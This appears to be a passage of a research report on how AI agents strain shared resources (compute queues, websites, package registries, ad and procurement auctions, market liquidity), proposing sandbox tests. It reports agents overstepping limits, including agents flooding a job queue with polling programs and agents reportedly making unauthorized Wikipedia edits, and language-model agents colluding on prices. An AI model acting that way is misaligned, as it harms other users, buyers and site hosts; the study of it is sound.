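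The hourly rent for an Nvidia Blackwell chip also rose, from $2.75 to $4.08 in two months. One-year contracts for the older H100 rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis found that customers who held GPUs without a long contract would not give them up even at the higher prices. It is sensible for each customer to keep a GPU in case they can't get another, but this leaves fewer for everyone else. Operators couldn't add machines quickly, because data centres take years to build and other buyers had already claimed the electricity available through 2026.

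The shortage continued into the autumn. In October 2025, customers sent Google's models seven billion tokens a minute through its API (Alphabet, *2025 Q3 Earnings Call*, 2025). A year later the figure was nearly 32 billion, up 40% in three months (Rijo, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, 2026). Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said its new model Gemini 4 Argon had drawn heavy use despite limited capacity (The Free Press Journal, *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*). Anthropic also wrote in its filing that customers wanted more computing than it had.

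Between January and late October, rents rose 160% for Nvidia's H200 and 120% for its Blackwell B200, but only 35% for the H100, according to figures from the investment firm a16z in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Cloud companies that had once rented out GPUs without a long commitment now wanted multi-year contracts, often with as much as 30% paid in advance. Some customers signed for more capacity than they needed, as the Wall Street Journal reported in October, and start-ups whose products sold worse than expected had to resell the excess.

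Outages are a poor measure of congestion because they also have other causes. On 10 November, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 returned overload errors for about four minutes, according to Exame's *Claude fora do ar?* (2026). Three days later, users had trouble with Claude for several hours, but the first of that day's two incidents was a login fault, according to Hindustan Times' *Claude suffers two outages in one day*. The spring's 23 hours of downtime may include similar faults.

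### Who pays for the delay

An agent that adds a job to a busy cluster may cause long delays that it doesn't bear itself. In the cluster with 50 jobs waiting at ten o'clock, each job takes 36 seconds. One more job submitted at ten adds 36 seconds to the wait of each of the roughly 450 jobs that arrive before the queue clears, or about four and a half hours in total. The same job submitted at four in the afternoon, when there's no queue, delays nobody.

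A principal with a flat subscription pays nothing extra for either job until it reaches a limit. With metered billing at the same rate all day, it pays the same amount for each. That payment covers the 36 seconds of machine time but not the delays to other users, such as Retool, which had to move to another provider. Anthropic's peak-hour limits come closer to addressing the problem, because they restrict use when it delays other people most. A higher price at busy times would do the same while letting urgent work through.

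Providers moved towards metering in 2026. In early April, OpenAI switched business customers of its coding agent Codex from a flat price per message to a charge for tokens. *Rising AI demand sees supplies dwindle and costs rise* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Anthropic planned to charge some business customers for computing on top of a flat fee per user, which could triple the bills of some of its heaviest users. By October, companies were watching their AI spending more closely and limiting their engineers' use, according to Hindustan Times' *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon*. Principals do seem to respond to a bill, but charging for tokens only gives them a reason to use fewer, with no incentive to move work to quieter hours. Their agents may not respond unless someone tells them what the work costs.

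### A flooded job queue

Agents can also overload a system just by repeatedly asking whether it has room. In an experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents managed job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. When they had no other way to coordinate, they soon set up background programs that polled the system 30 times a second to try to get a job accepted. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million job requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

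An agent can improve its chance of getting computing capacity by polling faster, but the advantage disappears if every agent does the same. Suppose ten agents each ask once a second and a free place goes to whichever request arrives next, so each agent has a 10% chance of getting it. If one agent starts asking 30 times a second, its chance rises to 30 in 39, or 77%. If all ten do so, each has a 10% chance again, and the system handles 30 times the original traffic. A scheduler like Slurm removes this incentive by keeping waiting jobs in a queue. A user submits a job once, and asking about it again doesn't move it up.

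Anthropic did not report which model it used, how many agents took part, what their instructions were, how long the runs lasted or how many there were. It also left out the queue's capacity, so readers cannot tell how much harm the polling did. If the system had room for 120 jobs, the agents filled almost all of it and wasted only their requests, but if it had room for 10,000, the polling kept nearly all of it from being used. The number of agents matters too, because one program polling 30 times a second would need 22 hours to send 2.4 million requests, while a hundred such programs would need 13 minutes. Without the number of runs, readers also cannot tell whether the run with 117 jobs was typical, and it may have been the worst of many.

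Anthropic suggests that a central forum, where agents could agree on rules for using the system, might prevent such floods, depending on the agents' instructions and how readily the model cooperates. It gives no results for the job queue with a forum. The experiment is good evidence that agents can flood a queue in this way, but an operator can't use it to estimate how often they would or how much work would be lost.

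### Features a sandbox would need

A sandbox for computing capacity needs a fixed amount of capacity each round, which expires if unused, and a queue that carries over to the next round. Some jobs should be more urgent than others, and demand should rise and fall over the day so that agents can help one another by moving work to quieter hours. Researchers would have to measure how late the urgent jobs finish and how long machines stand idle while the queue is empty, because survival time would again be the wrong score.

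The scheduling rule would determine which GovSim findings could carry over. With first come, first served, one agent that submits far too many jobs delays everyone behind it, so the finding that a greedy newcomer harms its group should hold, though the size of the harm may differ. Fair-share scheduling would limit that harm by moving the newcomer's later jobs down the queue as its use grew, but would not remove it, because a long job that has already started normally keeps its machine. Researchers could also run the same sandbox with flat, metered and peak-hour prices to see whether agents move their work when their principals pay more for busy hours.

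A sandbox could reproduce the flood in Anthropic's experiment only if agents could run programs that send requests automatically, and if refusing a request used some of the system's capacity. GovSim can't produce such a flood because each agent submits only one catch a month.

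## Web bandwidth and public software servers

Unlike a research cluster, an open website usually has no list of users and no scheduler that can tell them apart. Anyone can request a page without an account, and the host pays for the machines and network connections that deliver it. Some visitors are people with browsers, and others are crawlers, which are programs that request many pages and copy their contents. Many crawlers now collect text and images to train AI models.

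An open website is closer to Hardin's pasture than a rate limit or a job queue is, and in one respect its users have even less reason to hold back. Hardin's herder bears a fraction of the damage from each extra animal, whereas a crawler's operator pays none of the host's bill and may not need the site again once it has its copy. Read the Docs, which hosts software manuals, reported in *AI crawlers need to be more respectful* (2024) that a single crawler downloaded 73 terabytes of its zipped pages in May 2024, at a cost of over $5,000, or about $70 a terabyte. Read the Docs blocked the crawler, reported the fault to the company that ran it and started working with the company on reimbursement.

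### What makes a request expensive

Large websites store copies of popular pages in caches near their readers. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, has caches in several regions, which forward requests for any other page to a core data centre. The core may have to deliver an article only a few times even if a million people read it, but a crawler that reads a million obscure articles once each sends nearly every request to the core. *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) reports that bots made about 35% of pageviews but at least 65% of the most expensive traffic. Bots therefore caused roughly three and a half times as much expensive traffic per pageview as people did.

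Large files cost more to serve because they take up more of the network connection. Wikimedia's bandwidth use for images and video grew by 50% between January 2024 and April 2025, largely because programs were copying its image library, Wikimedia Commons. When the former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people streamed a 90-minute video of a 1980 debate. Network traffic doubled, some connections filled up for about an hour, and pages loaded slowly for some readers. Mueller and colleagues argue that the steady load from bots leaves less room for such surges. A crawler therefore costs the host money even when traffic is light, and also slows pages for other visitors when traffic is heavy.

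Code hosts have a further problem, because their servers build many pages only when someone requests them. Programmers track changes to software with Git, and anyone can download a public project's whole history at once by cloning it. The host also offers a web page for each commit, or saved change. The Linux kernel has about 1.48 million commits, and its public server, git.kernel.org, holds about 922 forks, which are copies that developers work on separately. The forks share most of their stored data, but each has its own web addresses, so there are about 1.36 billion commit pages, most of them duplicates.

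In *Creepy crawlies*, Ryabitsev (2026) reported in August that, at any moment, 14 of the site's processor cores were doing nothing but building commit pages for scrapers. This took more processor time than all legitimate use, including clones. A crawler could have obtained the same history with far less work by cloning the project once. Crawlers can often collect the same amount while using less of the resource, as an agent on an API quota can by reusing stored text.

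### Two services that crawlers overloaded

Outside programs can search Wikidata, Wikimedia's database of facts, through a public query service. Scrapers overloaded this service on 7 May 2026. The outage lasted just under four days, and at its peak, half of all outside requests timed out, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026).

The engineers' log, Wikimedia Foundation's *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad* (2026), shows how the overload spread. The service's own rate limiter refused updates from Wikimedia's indexing software, so the data went out of date. The delay triggered a safeguard that slowed requests to Wikidata itself. On the Friday, engineers set limits based on a sample of one in every 128 requests across all Wikimedia sites, but the sample missed a scraper. They found it on the Monday in the query service's own logs, and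 blocking it brought timeouts back to normal. Such a sample counts requests, so a scraper that sends relatively few but heavy queries may barely appear in it.

In October, Wikimedia reported that OpenAI agents had sent the service hundreds of thousands of queries, which may have contributed to the outage, according to Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits and millions of requests* (2026). OpenAI was reviewing the activity with Wikimedia and had not confirmed the link, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI agents allegedly tried to hack Wikipedia tools, flooded its systems*. In its incident report, Wikimedia blamed scrapers but did not name a company. The outage is good evidence that automated queries can disrupt a shared service, but we can't tell from it how much of the damage AI agents caused.

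The small code host SourceHut had a longer incident in March 2025. Its status page lists 168 hours and 30 minutes of downtime caused by crawlers (SourceHut, 2025), but that figure covers the whole time the incident was open and doesn't mean the site was unreachable all week. That month, SourceHut's founder, DeVault (2025), wrote in *Please Stop Externalizing Your Costs Directly Into My Face* that the crawlers requested every page of every project's history, including "git blame" pages, which show who last changed each line of a file. They came from tens of thousands of addresses, mostly home connections, and dealing with them took between 20% and 100% of DeVault's working time in any given week. SourceHut (2026) reported in August 2026 that crawlers were still causing outages.

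### Training crawlers and agents that browse for a user

AI bots made up 13% of all web traffic by September 2026, and their visits to websites had grown by more than 60% in a year, according to figures from the data company 51Degrees (Benjamin 2026, *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic*). A total like this combines programs that use websites very differently. A training crawler tries to collect everything on a site, including pages that people rarely read, and it can wait. An agent answering a user's question needs the current version of a few pages immediately. IBM's *Can humans and bots share the Internet?* notes that AI search engines need constant, real-time access.

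Agents answering users' questions and crawlers collecting training data put different loads on servers and call for different remedies. If a thousand users ask their agents about the same news story, the agents probably request the same few articles, which a cache can serve with little work. A training crawler requests pages that aren't in the cache far more often, but its operator could replace millions of requests with one bulk download. Bulk downloads don't help an agent checking today's news, because a copy from last month is out of date. Agents can also add traffic, for example by opening 50 pages to answer a question for which the user would have opened five.

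How much of the load comes from each kind of bot is uncertain. A server's log records a program's address and the name it supplies, but not why it requested the page. Petrillo and Müller, who work for the foundation, point out in their slides, *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, that anyone can pretend to be a particular company's bot. Mueller and colleagues think scraping for training data causes most of Wikimedia's growth in requests, but their 65% figure covers all bots. An operator therefore can't use it to measure the load from agents, or assume that traffic will fall once the training companies have their copies.

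### Package registries

Agents also use the web when they write software. Most programs depend on packages, ready-made components that a computer downloads from a public registry. Maven Central is the main registry for the programming language Java, and PyPI is a registry for Python. The common-pool resource is the registry's capacity, not the packages.

Much of the traffic comes from downloading the same packages repeatedly. If a firm tests its software 1,000 times a day, each time on a fresh machine that needs 200 packages, it makes 200,000 downloads a day. With its own cache, it would download those 200 packages once and then fetch only new versions. Brian Fox of Sonatype, which runs Maven Central, found in 2024 that 1% of IP addresses used 83% of the registry's bandwidth (Sonatype, *Maven Central and the Tragedy of the Commons*). Many of those addresses belonged to some of the world's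 largest companies. In March 2026, Fox put the figure at 82% for less than 1% of addresses (*Open source devs consider making hogs pay for every download*, 2026).

One address may represent many users, though, since thousands of customers may reach the registry through one cloud provider. The figures show that use is concentrated, but not how many organisations are responsible.

Eight organisations that run or support registries complained in September 2025 that a few donors paid for infrastructure that most large commercial users used for free. Their joint statement, Eclipse Foundation's *Open infrastructure is not free* (2025), proposed partnerships that fund registries in proportion to use, paid tiers for heavy users, and extra services such as usage statistics. In a second letter in May 2026, OpenSSF's *Open Infrastructure Is Not Free, Part II* (2026), the registries said they expected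 to serve over 10 trillion downloads that year, at a cost of millions of dollars.

A firm might never notice its share of the cost because each download costs so little. If the total bill were $10 million, each download would cost a millionth of a dollar, and the firm with 200,000 downloads a day would owe 20 cents a day. Even if the bill were ten times larger, the firm would owe $2 a day. A charge at that level would help fund the registry, but only the very largest users would notice it, and the firm would have little reason to spend an engineer's time on a cache.

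*Sustainable Package Registries* (2026), from the open-source security foundation OpenSSF, reports that by September 2026 downloads from package registries were growing by 30 to 50% a year while funding stayed flat. It attributes the growth mainly to coding agents. At 40% a year, downloads double in about two years. The companies on OpenSSF's governing board said they intended to become paying customers of the registries, but they have not yet paid.

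Maven Central has started to limit its heaviest users. According to Sonatype's *429 Too Many Requests and Maven Central consumption limits*, it counts the combined traffic of an organisation or shared network, and its blocks start short but can grow to 30 days if the overuse continues. Ostrom's design principles also include escalating penalties. But a careful user can still be refused because of others on the same network. Sonatype doubts that limits are enough. Its *Open Is Not Costless* argues that heavy users will learn where the limits are unless the incentives change.

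### What each defence changes

The oldest defence is robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a site crawlers should stay out of. Nothing enforces it, so the site remains open access. It worked reasonably well for search engines. Their crawlers identified themselves, slowed down when a server returned errors and brought visitors back to the site, according to Wikimedia Foundation's *Quo Vadis, Crawlers?* (2026). A company that collects training data sends back few visitors, so it risks less than a search engine by ignoring the file. Carelessness also contributes. Petrillo and Müller found that large companies don't always know about their own traffic, and that several teams in one company may each take the same data.

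A host can also publish a usage limit. In April 2025 Wikimedia asked anyone downloading its media files to use at most two connections at once and 25 megabits a second, according to a comment printed with Mueller and colleagues' article. At that speed a crawler can download 270 gigabytes a day, so the 73 terabytes from Read the Docs would have taken nine months. The commenter objected that Wikimedia had offered no bulk download of its images for over a decade, which left even considerate users without an efficient way to get them. Mueller replied that companies also scrape material that is available in bulk, because they prefer one tool that works on every site. They can both be right, because a bulk download helps researchers who want to behave well but does little about a crawler that nobody has adapted to the site.

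SourceHut installed a proof-of-work program called Anubis, which makes a visitor's browser solve a puzzle before it can see a page. A reader hardly notices a second of computing, but a crawler that keeps changing its address may have to solve the puzzle again each time. Even so, the crawler's operator would pay little. Five million one-second puzzles take about 1,400 core hours, which would cost $70 at five cents an hour. Much of the protection may come from bots being unable to run the puzzle at all, since Mueller and colleagues found that only a fraction of Wikimedia's expensive traffic ran the JavaScript in the site's pages as a browser would. The host receives none of the $70, so proof of work can discourage use but can't pay for capacity.

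Blocking lets a host exclude visitors, provided it can recognise them. By March 2026 Wikimedia was blocking or slowing about 25% of all automated requests. Crawler operators have responded by renting residential proxies, which route requests through ordinary people's home and mobile connections. In OSnews' *The day I logged 1 in every 2000 public IPv4*, the owner of a small private server counted over five million requests in 24 hours from about two million addresses. That averages two and a half requests per address, fewer than a human visitor might make, so a per-address limit strict enough to stop the crawlers would also stop readers.

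With signed identities, a bot's operator attaches a digital signature to every request, and the site checks it against a key the operator has published. Nobody else can then pose as that bot, and the site can give the operator one allowance, however many agents it sends. But an operator who wants to hide a bot can leave the signature out, so the scheme helps only if unsigned visitors get a smaller allowance. Wikimedia applies the same principle to its APIs by giving higher limits to users who identify themselves more firmly, though it doesn't specifically require signatures.

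With payment per crawl, a site delivers a page only to crawlers that pay the price it sets. Delivery then becomes more like a private good, and the host has money to add capacity. A single price for every page would be too high for a cached article and too low for a page of code history. The site also has to block crawlers that don't pay, or they have no reason to start paying. Wikimedia has sold companies a faster, supported service called Wikimedia Enterprise since 2021, as IBM describes, but the service competes with free copies of the same articles.

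### When open sites close to readers

Each of these defences also makes the web harder to access. On SourceHut, people whose browsers don't run JavaScript have to log in to see project pages, although they can still clone the code. During the May outage, Wikimedia imposed emergency limits that also affected legitimate users, and later lifted them. According to Novaknown, a block on the same query service in January had shut out someone whose program made two requests an hour. Wikimedia blames residential proxies for many of the checks that visitors across the web must now pass to prove they are human.

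Fewer people may also visit the sites. Human pageviews on Wikipedia in 2025 were roughly 8% lower than in the same months of 2024, according to a Wikimedia statement quoted by FlowingData. The foundation attributes this to social media and to search engines that answer questions directly, often from Wikipedia's own articles. This problem is separate from server load, because an AI company could download a single bulk copy, cause no congestion and still draw readers away.

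Losing readers could harm a website for longer than overloading its connection, which is free again as soon as the traffic stops. Some readers become editors or donors, who keep the articles accurate and the servers running, and a site that loses these contributors has fewer people to attract new ones. In this respect an open website has regrowth, as the fishery does. The 8% figure measures only reading, so it doesn't show how many editors or donations Wikipedia has lost.

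### Building a sandbox for an open website

GovSim has no equivalent of a website host. A sandbox for web bandwidth needs a host that pays for every request, gains nothing from the crawling, and can restrict access or shut down the site. Agents should have more than one way to get the same material, such as page by page or as a bulk copy that takes some effort to find and unpack. Researchers could then test whether agents choose the method that is cheaper for the host, and whether knowing the host's costs affects their choice.

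That would test one of GovSim's more useful findings in a harder case. The fishing agents held back when they had a figure for the safe catch, but staying within it protected their own later catches as well as everyone else's. Staying within Wikimedia's limit of 25 megabits a second protects Wikimedia's budget, so an agent has little self-interested reason to do it, though it might comply because its instructions or training favour considerate behaviour.

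The agents should also be strangers who can change their addresses and can't see one another's use. As with Atlassian's shared pool, GovSim's runs without discussion are the better comparison. The host should see only a sample of the traffic, and any block it imposes should risk shutting out innocent visitors. Simulated readers need to share the site with the agents, because the number of readers who get their pages is a better score than the amount the agents collect.

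A short game would model only congestion. A longer one should let some readers become contributors and let the host run out of money. The site could then collapse in GovSim's sense even though its bandwidth recovers every second. One heavy user would probably still harm the rest, as the greedy newcomer did in the fishery. But a sandbox version of a software registry should let that user install a cache, since a firm that repeats the same downloads could stop most of them and lose nothing.

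## Advertising and procurement auctions

Many websites sell advertising space by auction, and the winning bidder pays for it, whereas crawlers rarely pay for what they take from a site. When someone opens a page, programs acting for advertisers bid for a slot on it, and the auction ends in a fraction of a second. Procurement auctions run in reverse. A government or company describes a job in a tender, suppliers offer prices, and the cheapest acceptable offer usually wins.

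An advertising slot is a private good rather than a common-pool resource. As with a common-pool resource, one advertiser's win leaves nothing for the others, but the platform that runs the auction can refuse any bidder. Agents also can't deplete the supply by competing for it, since each page view creates a new slot. Hardin's argument assumes that users ignore the harm they do to others, but an auction can charge them for it.

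### What the winner pays for

Suppose three advertisers value a slot at $10, $8 and $5. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If all three bid what the slot is worth to them, the first advertiser wins and pays $8. Without the first advertiser, the second would have won a slot it values at $8, so the winner pays exactly the value that the others lose. GovSim's agents, by contrast, pay nothing when their catches leave fewer fish for the others.

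The advertisers also have no reason to misstate their values. The first would still pay $8 if it bid $9, and would lose a profitable slot if it bid $7. The second could win by bidding $11, but would pay $10 for a slot worth $8 to it.

Now suppose a fourth advertiser joins and values the slot at $9. The first still wins but pays $9, so it is $1 worse off and the seller is $1 better off. Economists call this price effect a pecuniary externality. It moves money between parties without changing how much value the slot creates. A real external cost destroys value. Suppose instead that the fourth advertiser never joins, but a flood of requests delays the $10 bid until it is too late, and the slot goes to the advertiser that values it at $8. Two dollars of value are lost, and whoever caused the flood bears none of that loss. Agents that merely bid up the price of advertising aren't overusing a resource,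 although small advertisers may still have good reason to complain.

Duplicate requests can create an external cost of this sort. A website can offer one ad slot through several exchanges, each of which requests bids from advertisers' systems. If eight exchanges each send a request to the same 20 systems, those systems process 160 requests for one slot. The website may get a slightly better price, but the bidders pay for most of the extra computing. The slot is not a shared resource, but the bidders' machines are, and they have the same congestion problem as a research cluster.

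### Bidders that follow a target

By 2026, automated bidding was the prevalent way to manage advertising campaigns, according to *Complexity of Autobidding Equilibria in GSP Sponsored Shopping* (2026). An advertiser sets a goal, such as getting the most sales at an average cost of no more than $20 each, and an agent works out the bid for every slot. Unlike the three advertisers above, the agent gains nothing by saving a dollar as long as its average cost meets the target.

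Agents that maximize value subject to a minimum return on spending can waste value even when every winner pays the second-highest bid. Suppose agents A and B each want as much value as possible and must get at least $1 of value for every $1 they spend. Slot 1 is worth $11 to A and $100 to B. Slot 2 is worth $90 to A and nothing to B. The best allocation gives slot 1 to B and slot 2 to A, for a total value of $190. But A can bid 11 times its values, or $121 and $990, while B bids $100 for slot 1. A then wins both slots, paying $100 for slot 1 and nothing for slot 2. The $100 equals the value B loses, but A still meets its target because the two slots together are worth $101 to it. B can't win slot 1 without paying $121 for something worth $100. The total value is $101, or 53% of the best possible.

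This is a version, with round numbers, of an example from Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta (2019), in *Autobidding with Constraints*, who proved that the loss can't get much worse. They measured liquid welfare, the most that a seller with full information could collect from the advertisers:

LW = Σ min{ Bᵢ, Vᵢ/τᵢ }

Here Bᵢ is advertiser i's budget, Vᵢ is the value of the slots it wins, and τᵢ is the value it requires per dollar spent. An equilibrium is a state in which no agent can do better by changing its own bids. The price of anarchy is the best possible liquid welfare divided by the liquid welfare in the worst equilibrium. Aggarwal and colleagues showed that this ratio is at most 2, so in equilibrium, agents that each pursue their own target achieve at least half the liquid welfare a central planner could.

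The proof is short when there are no budgets and every τ is 1. Take each slot that the planner would give to some agent. If the agent wins it anyway, its value is already part of the equilibrium total. If another agent wins it, that winner pays at least the first agent's bid, which is never below the slot's value to the first agent. The best total is therefore at most the equilibrium total plus all payments. Since no agent spends more than the value it receives, payments can't exceed the equilibrium total, and so

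best total ≤ equilibrium total + payments ≤ 2 × equilibrium total

The theorem assumes that each auction sells one slot and rewards truthful bids, and that the agents know what slots are worth and have reached an equilibrium. It also takes the advertisers' targets as given. *Strategic Budget Selection in a Competitive Autobidding World* (Feng, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) lets advertisers choose strategically what to tell their agents. The guarantee of one half still held when advertisers could declare budgets and settled on fixed choices. When they could state only a value per click or a return target, the loss could grow in proportion to the number of advertisers.

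A platform can't easily steer its bidders to a better equilibrium. In *Tight Inapproximability for Welfare-Maximizing Autobidding Equilibria*, Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026) proved that finding an equilibrium even slightly better than the worst is NP-hard, so no fast method works in every case unless P equals NP. But the platform can raise the welfare guarantee by adding minimum prices and bid adjustments based on estimated values, according to a survey by Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues (2024), *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising*. If each estimate is at least half the true value and never above it, the guarantee rises from 50% to 75%.

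### Learning programs that stop competing

An auction price covers the cost to others only if the bids reflect real values. Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, tested whether simple learning programs would keep bidding that way. Two programs competed for an item worth 1 to each of them and could bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. They used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q(b) of the long-run profit from each bid b. A program usually makes the bid with the highest estimate and sometimes tries another. After each auction it updates the estimate for the bid it made:

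new Q(b) = 0.95 × old Q(b) + 0.05 × (profit + 0.99 × highest Q)

The researchers ran each auction format 1,000 times, with a million auctions per run. The seller ended up with an average of 0.95, the highest bid available, in second-price auctions and 0.24 in first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid. The programs could not communicate, and their only record of past auctions was the list of estimates.

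Banchio and Skrzypacz traced most of the difference to what a winner learns. A program that bids 0.60 against 0.30 in a second-price auction pays 0.30, and would pay the same if it bid 0.35. In a first-price auction, it would save 0.25 by bidding 0.35, so winners keep lowering their bids towards their rivals' and the two programs tend to meet again at a low bid. The difference remained when the researchers let the programs try only neighbouring bids. When they started both formats at low bids, only the second-price programs returned to full competition.

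Competition returned to the first-price auctions when the programs were told, after each auction, the lowest bid that would have won. They could then update their estimates for all 19 possible bids, including those they had not made. Google began giving bidders this figure in 2019, when it moved its advertising exchange to first-price auctions. However, *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) points out that the gap between the formats came entirely from Q-learning and might not appear with other algorithms.

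### Language models as bidders and sellers

Telling language models the lowest winning bid didn't guarantee that they would compete. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of GPT-4 agents into repeated first-price auctions and gave them this information each time. One clause in the instructions decided whether the agents competed. Agents reminded that lower bids lead to lower payments made an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value each, which left the seller about 77%. Those reminded that higher bids win more often averaged 0.6%. Each version had only 12 runs, and the model is now old.

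Most of the study by Fish and colleagues concerns two agents that set prices for rival firms selling similar products over 300 rounds. Each agent has to maximise its own firm's long-run profit and sees its rival's past prices, but can't send messages. When the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average price in the last 50 rounds was 1.79, compared with 1.47 under competition and 1.92 for a monopolist that owned both firms. To find out why prices stay high, they restarted their GPT-4 runs from an earlier point and replaced an agent's written plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices.

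Anthropic ran a pricing game in 2026 with three to eight agents, all paying the same wholesale price and each trying to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, the agents explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. Without one, they matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board, which Anthropic also counts as collusion. The agreements are clear evidence of collusion, but the matching is weaker evidence because sellers with the same costs and similar products would also charge the same price, just above cost, under full competition. Anthropic did not report how far the matched prices were above the wholesale price, so readers can't tell how much buyers lost.

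Collusion without messages seems to depend on the number and mix of agents in the market. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that it weakened when there were more agents and when they differed in how much they valued future profit. Differences in model size didn't prevent it, because the larger model could set a high price and the smaller one could follow.

Replacing an agent can break up collusion without helping buyers. In a pilot for *Sticky Collusion* (2026), GPT-6-Luna agents played Fish and colleagues' pricing game in five markets. Prices settled into a band around the monopoly price in three markets and stayed above it in the other two. The researchers then continued each of the three colluding markets for ten rounds with the original agents, with one new agent, and with two new agents. Both firms stayed in the band in all 30 rounds with the original agents, in nine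 rounds with one new agent, and in one round with two. But prices went up after the replacements, because the new agents started near the highest price the instructions allowed.

The experiment closest to procurement concerns electricity, which grid operators buy from competing producers. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) simulated producers whose bidding programs learn from experience. The programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level, particularly when the network had reached its limits. A full power line can stop distant producers from supplying an area, which leaves local producers with less competition. The paper presents its results as an alarm bell rather than a conclusion.

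### When restraint does harm

GovSim's agents succeed when they agree to take less than they could, but suppliers who agree to hold back in a tender form a cartel. Say that three firms can do a job for $100,000, $110,000 and $120,000. If they compete, the cheapest firm wins with an offer just under $110,000. If they agree never to offer less than $180,000 and to take turns winning, the buyer pays about $70,000 more for each job. On average, $10,000 of that is waste, because the more expensive firms get their turns and the work costs more to do. The other $60,000 or so is a price effect, a transfer from the buyer to the suppliers.

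The fishery findings also mean something different here. Discussion helped the fishing agents keep to a limit and helped Anthropic's sellers agree on one. The greedy newcomer that damaged the lake corresponds to a supplier that undercuts the cartel, which is what the buyer needs. The universalization hint corresponds to the planted sentence about price wars, since both are warnings about what happens if everyone takes the immediate gain.

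A buyer's ability to attract competitive offers can also decline. Preparing an offer costs money, and honest suppliers who keep losing to a cartel may stop bidding. The buyer then receives fewer offers, and the remaining suppliers can collude more easily. This resembles the depletion of a stock more closely than anything in an advertising auction, but here the suppliers cause the depletion by cooperating with each other.

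How far this applies to real tenders is uncertain. The companies Fish and colleagues name as users of generative AI for pricing are airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu. These companies sell to consumers and don't submit sealed offers to a public buyer. Tenders also happen less often than price changes in an online shop, so agents have fewer chances to learn from one another's responses.

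Competition law in the United States and the European Union forbids agreements between rivals, but generally lets a firm watch its rivals' prices and match them on its own. Anthropic's agents with a private channel would probably be treated as making such agreements, while those that only read the listings board might not. American officials do not accept the use of a model as an excuse, and Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department as saying in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance". The European Commission's main guidance for public buyers, a 2021 notice on detecting collusion and excluding the bidders involved, predates language-model agents.

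Buyers can look for collusion in past bids. *Recurrent losers* (2026) uses public records from the Philippine public works department to search for cover bids, offers that a supplier deliberately makes too high so that an accomplice wins. But a cartel can also use published records to check that its members kept their promises.

### Choosing a game for auctions

A commons sandbox is the wrong model for the bidding itself. GovSim scores a fishery by how long the agents keep up their restraint, and if researchers scored a tender that way, the most stable cartel would score best. A repeated auction that includes a buyer would be more useful. The buyer should be able to reject every offer, set a maximum price and invite new suppliers, and the score should include both the price the buyer pays and the cost of the work.

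Such a sandbox has to copy the payment rule and the information that bidders receive, since changing either one turned collusion into competition among the Q-learning programs. It should vary the number of suppliers, the wording of their instructions and whether they all run on the same model. For advertising, the agents need return targets and budgets like those of real automated bidders, because an agent that only maximises profit would not make A's mistake of paying $100 for a slot worth $11.

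GovSim's approach fits better where bidders share something that the auction doesn't price. Duplicate requests use up computing capacity, and large numbers of machine-written offers would use up the time of the officials who read them. An agent that sends fewer of either helps everyone else, just as a GovSim agent does by leaving fish in the lake.

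## Market liquidity

Traders on a stock exchange share liquidity, the ability to buy or sell quickly without moving the price much. Anyone with a brokerage account can draw on it, and a large sale leaves less for the next seller, so it is a common-pool resource. Unlike GovSim's fishing agents, traders can add liquidity as well as take it.

### The order book

An exchange lists its traders' waiting offers in an order book. A trader who is in no hurry posts a limit order, which names a price and waits until someone accepts it or the trader cancels it. To sell immediately, a trader accepts the highest waiting offers to buy. Liquidity has three parts. Tightness is how small the gap is between the highest offer to buy and the lowest offer to sell (the spread). Depth is how many shares traders are offering to buy or sell near those prices. Resiliency is how fast new orders arrive after a large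 trade. *David vs Goliath (You against the Markets)* (2016) treats spread and depth as the static side of liquidity and resiliency as the dynamic side.

Suppose buyers have posted offers for 1,000 shares at $100.00, another 1,000 at $99.99, and so on down, a cent at a time. An agent that sells 5,000 shares uses up the top five offers, receives an average of $99.98 and leaves the best remaining offer at $99.95. If ten agents each sell 5,000 shares at once, they use up 50 price levels. The first agent still averages $99.98, but the tenth averages $99.53, and the best offer left is $99.50. Together they receive $12,250 less than they would have at $100.00. If buyers had replaced all the used offers after each sale, the agents would have received only $1,000 less.

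Most of that $12,250 is a price effect like those in an advertising auction, because the waiting buyers get the shares cheaply. The real external cost comes later, when people who need to sell can't find a reasonable price or when the fall in price sets off further sales.

### How the book refills

The economists Anna Obizhaeva and Jiang Wang proposed a widely used rule for the recovery. Their model assumes a "block-shaped" book like the one above, with equal numbers of shares at every price. *Reducing Obizhaeva-Wang type trade execution problems to LQ stochastic control problems* (2022) gives the rule as exponential decay at a constant rate. If a sale pushes the price down by D(0), the part of that displacement left after time t is

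D(t) = D(0) × e^(−ρt)

Here ρ is the recovery rate, and half the displacement disappears every 0.69/ρ units of time. The rule covers only the temporary part of a price change. A sale can also lower the price permanently if other traders take it as a sign of bad news.

If the half-life is one minute, the ten agents' 50-cent displacement shrinks to 25 cents after one minute and 12.5 cents after two. If they had taken turns, with one selling each minute, the tenth would have started with the price down less than five cents, and the group would have given up about $3,000 instead of $12,250. Agents can therefore share this resource better by spreading out their sales, without selling less in total.

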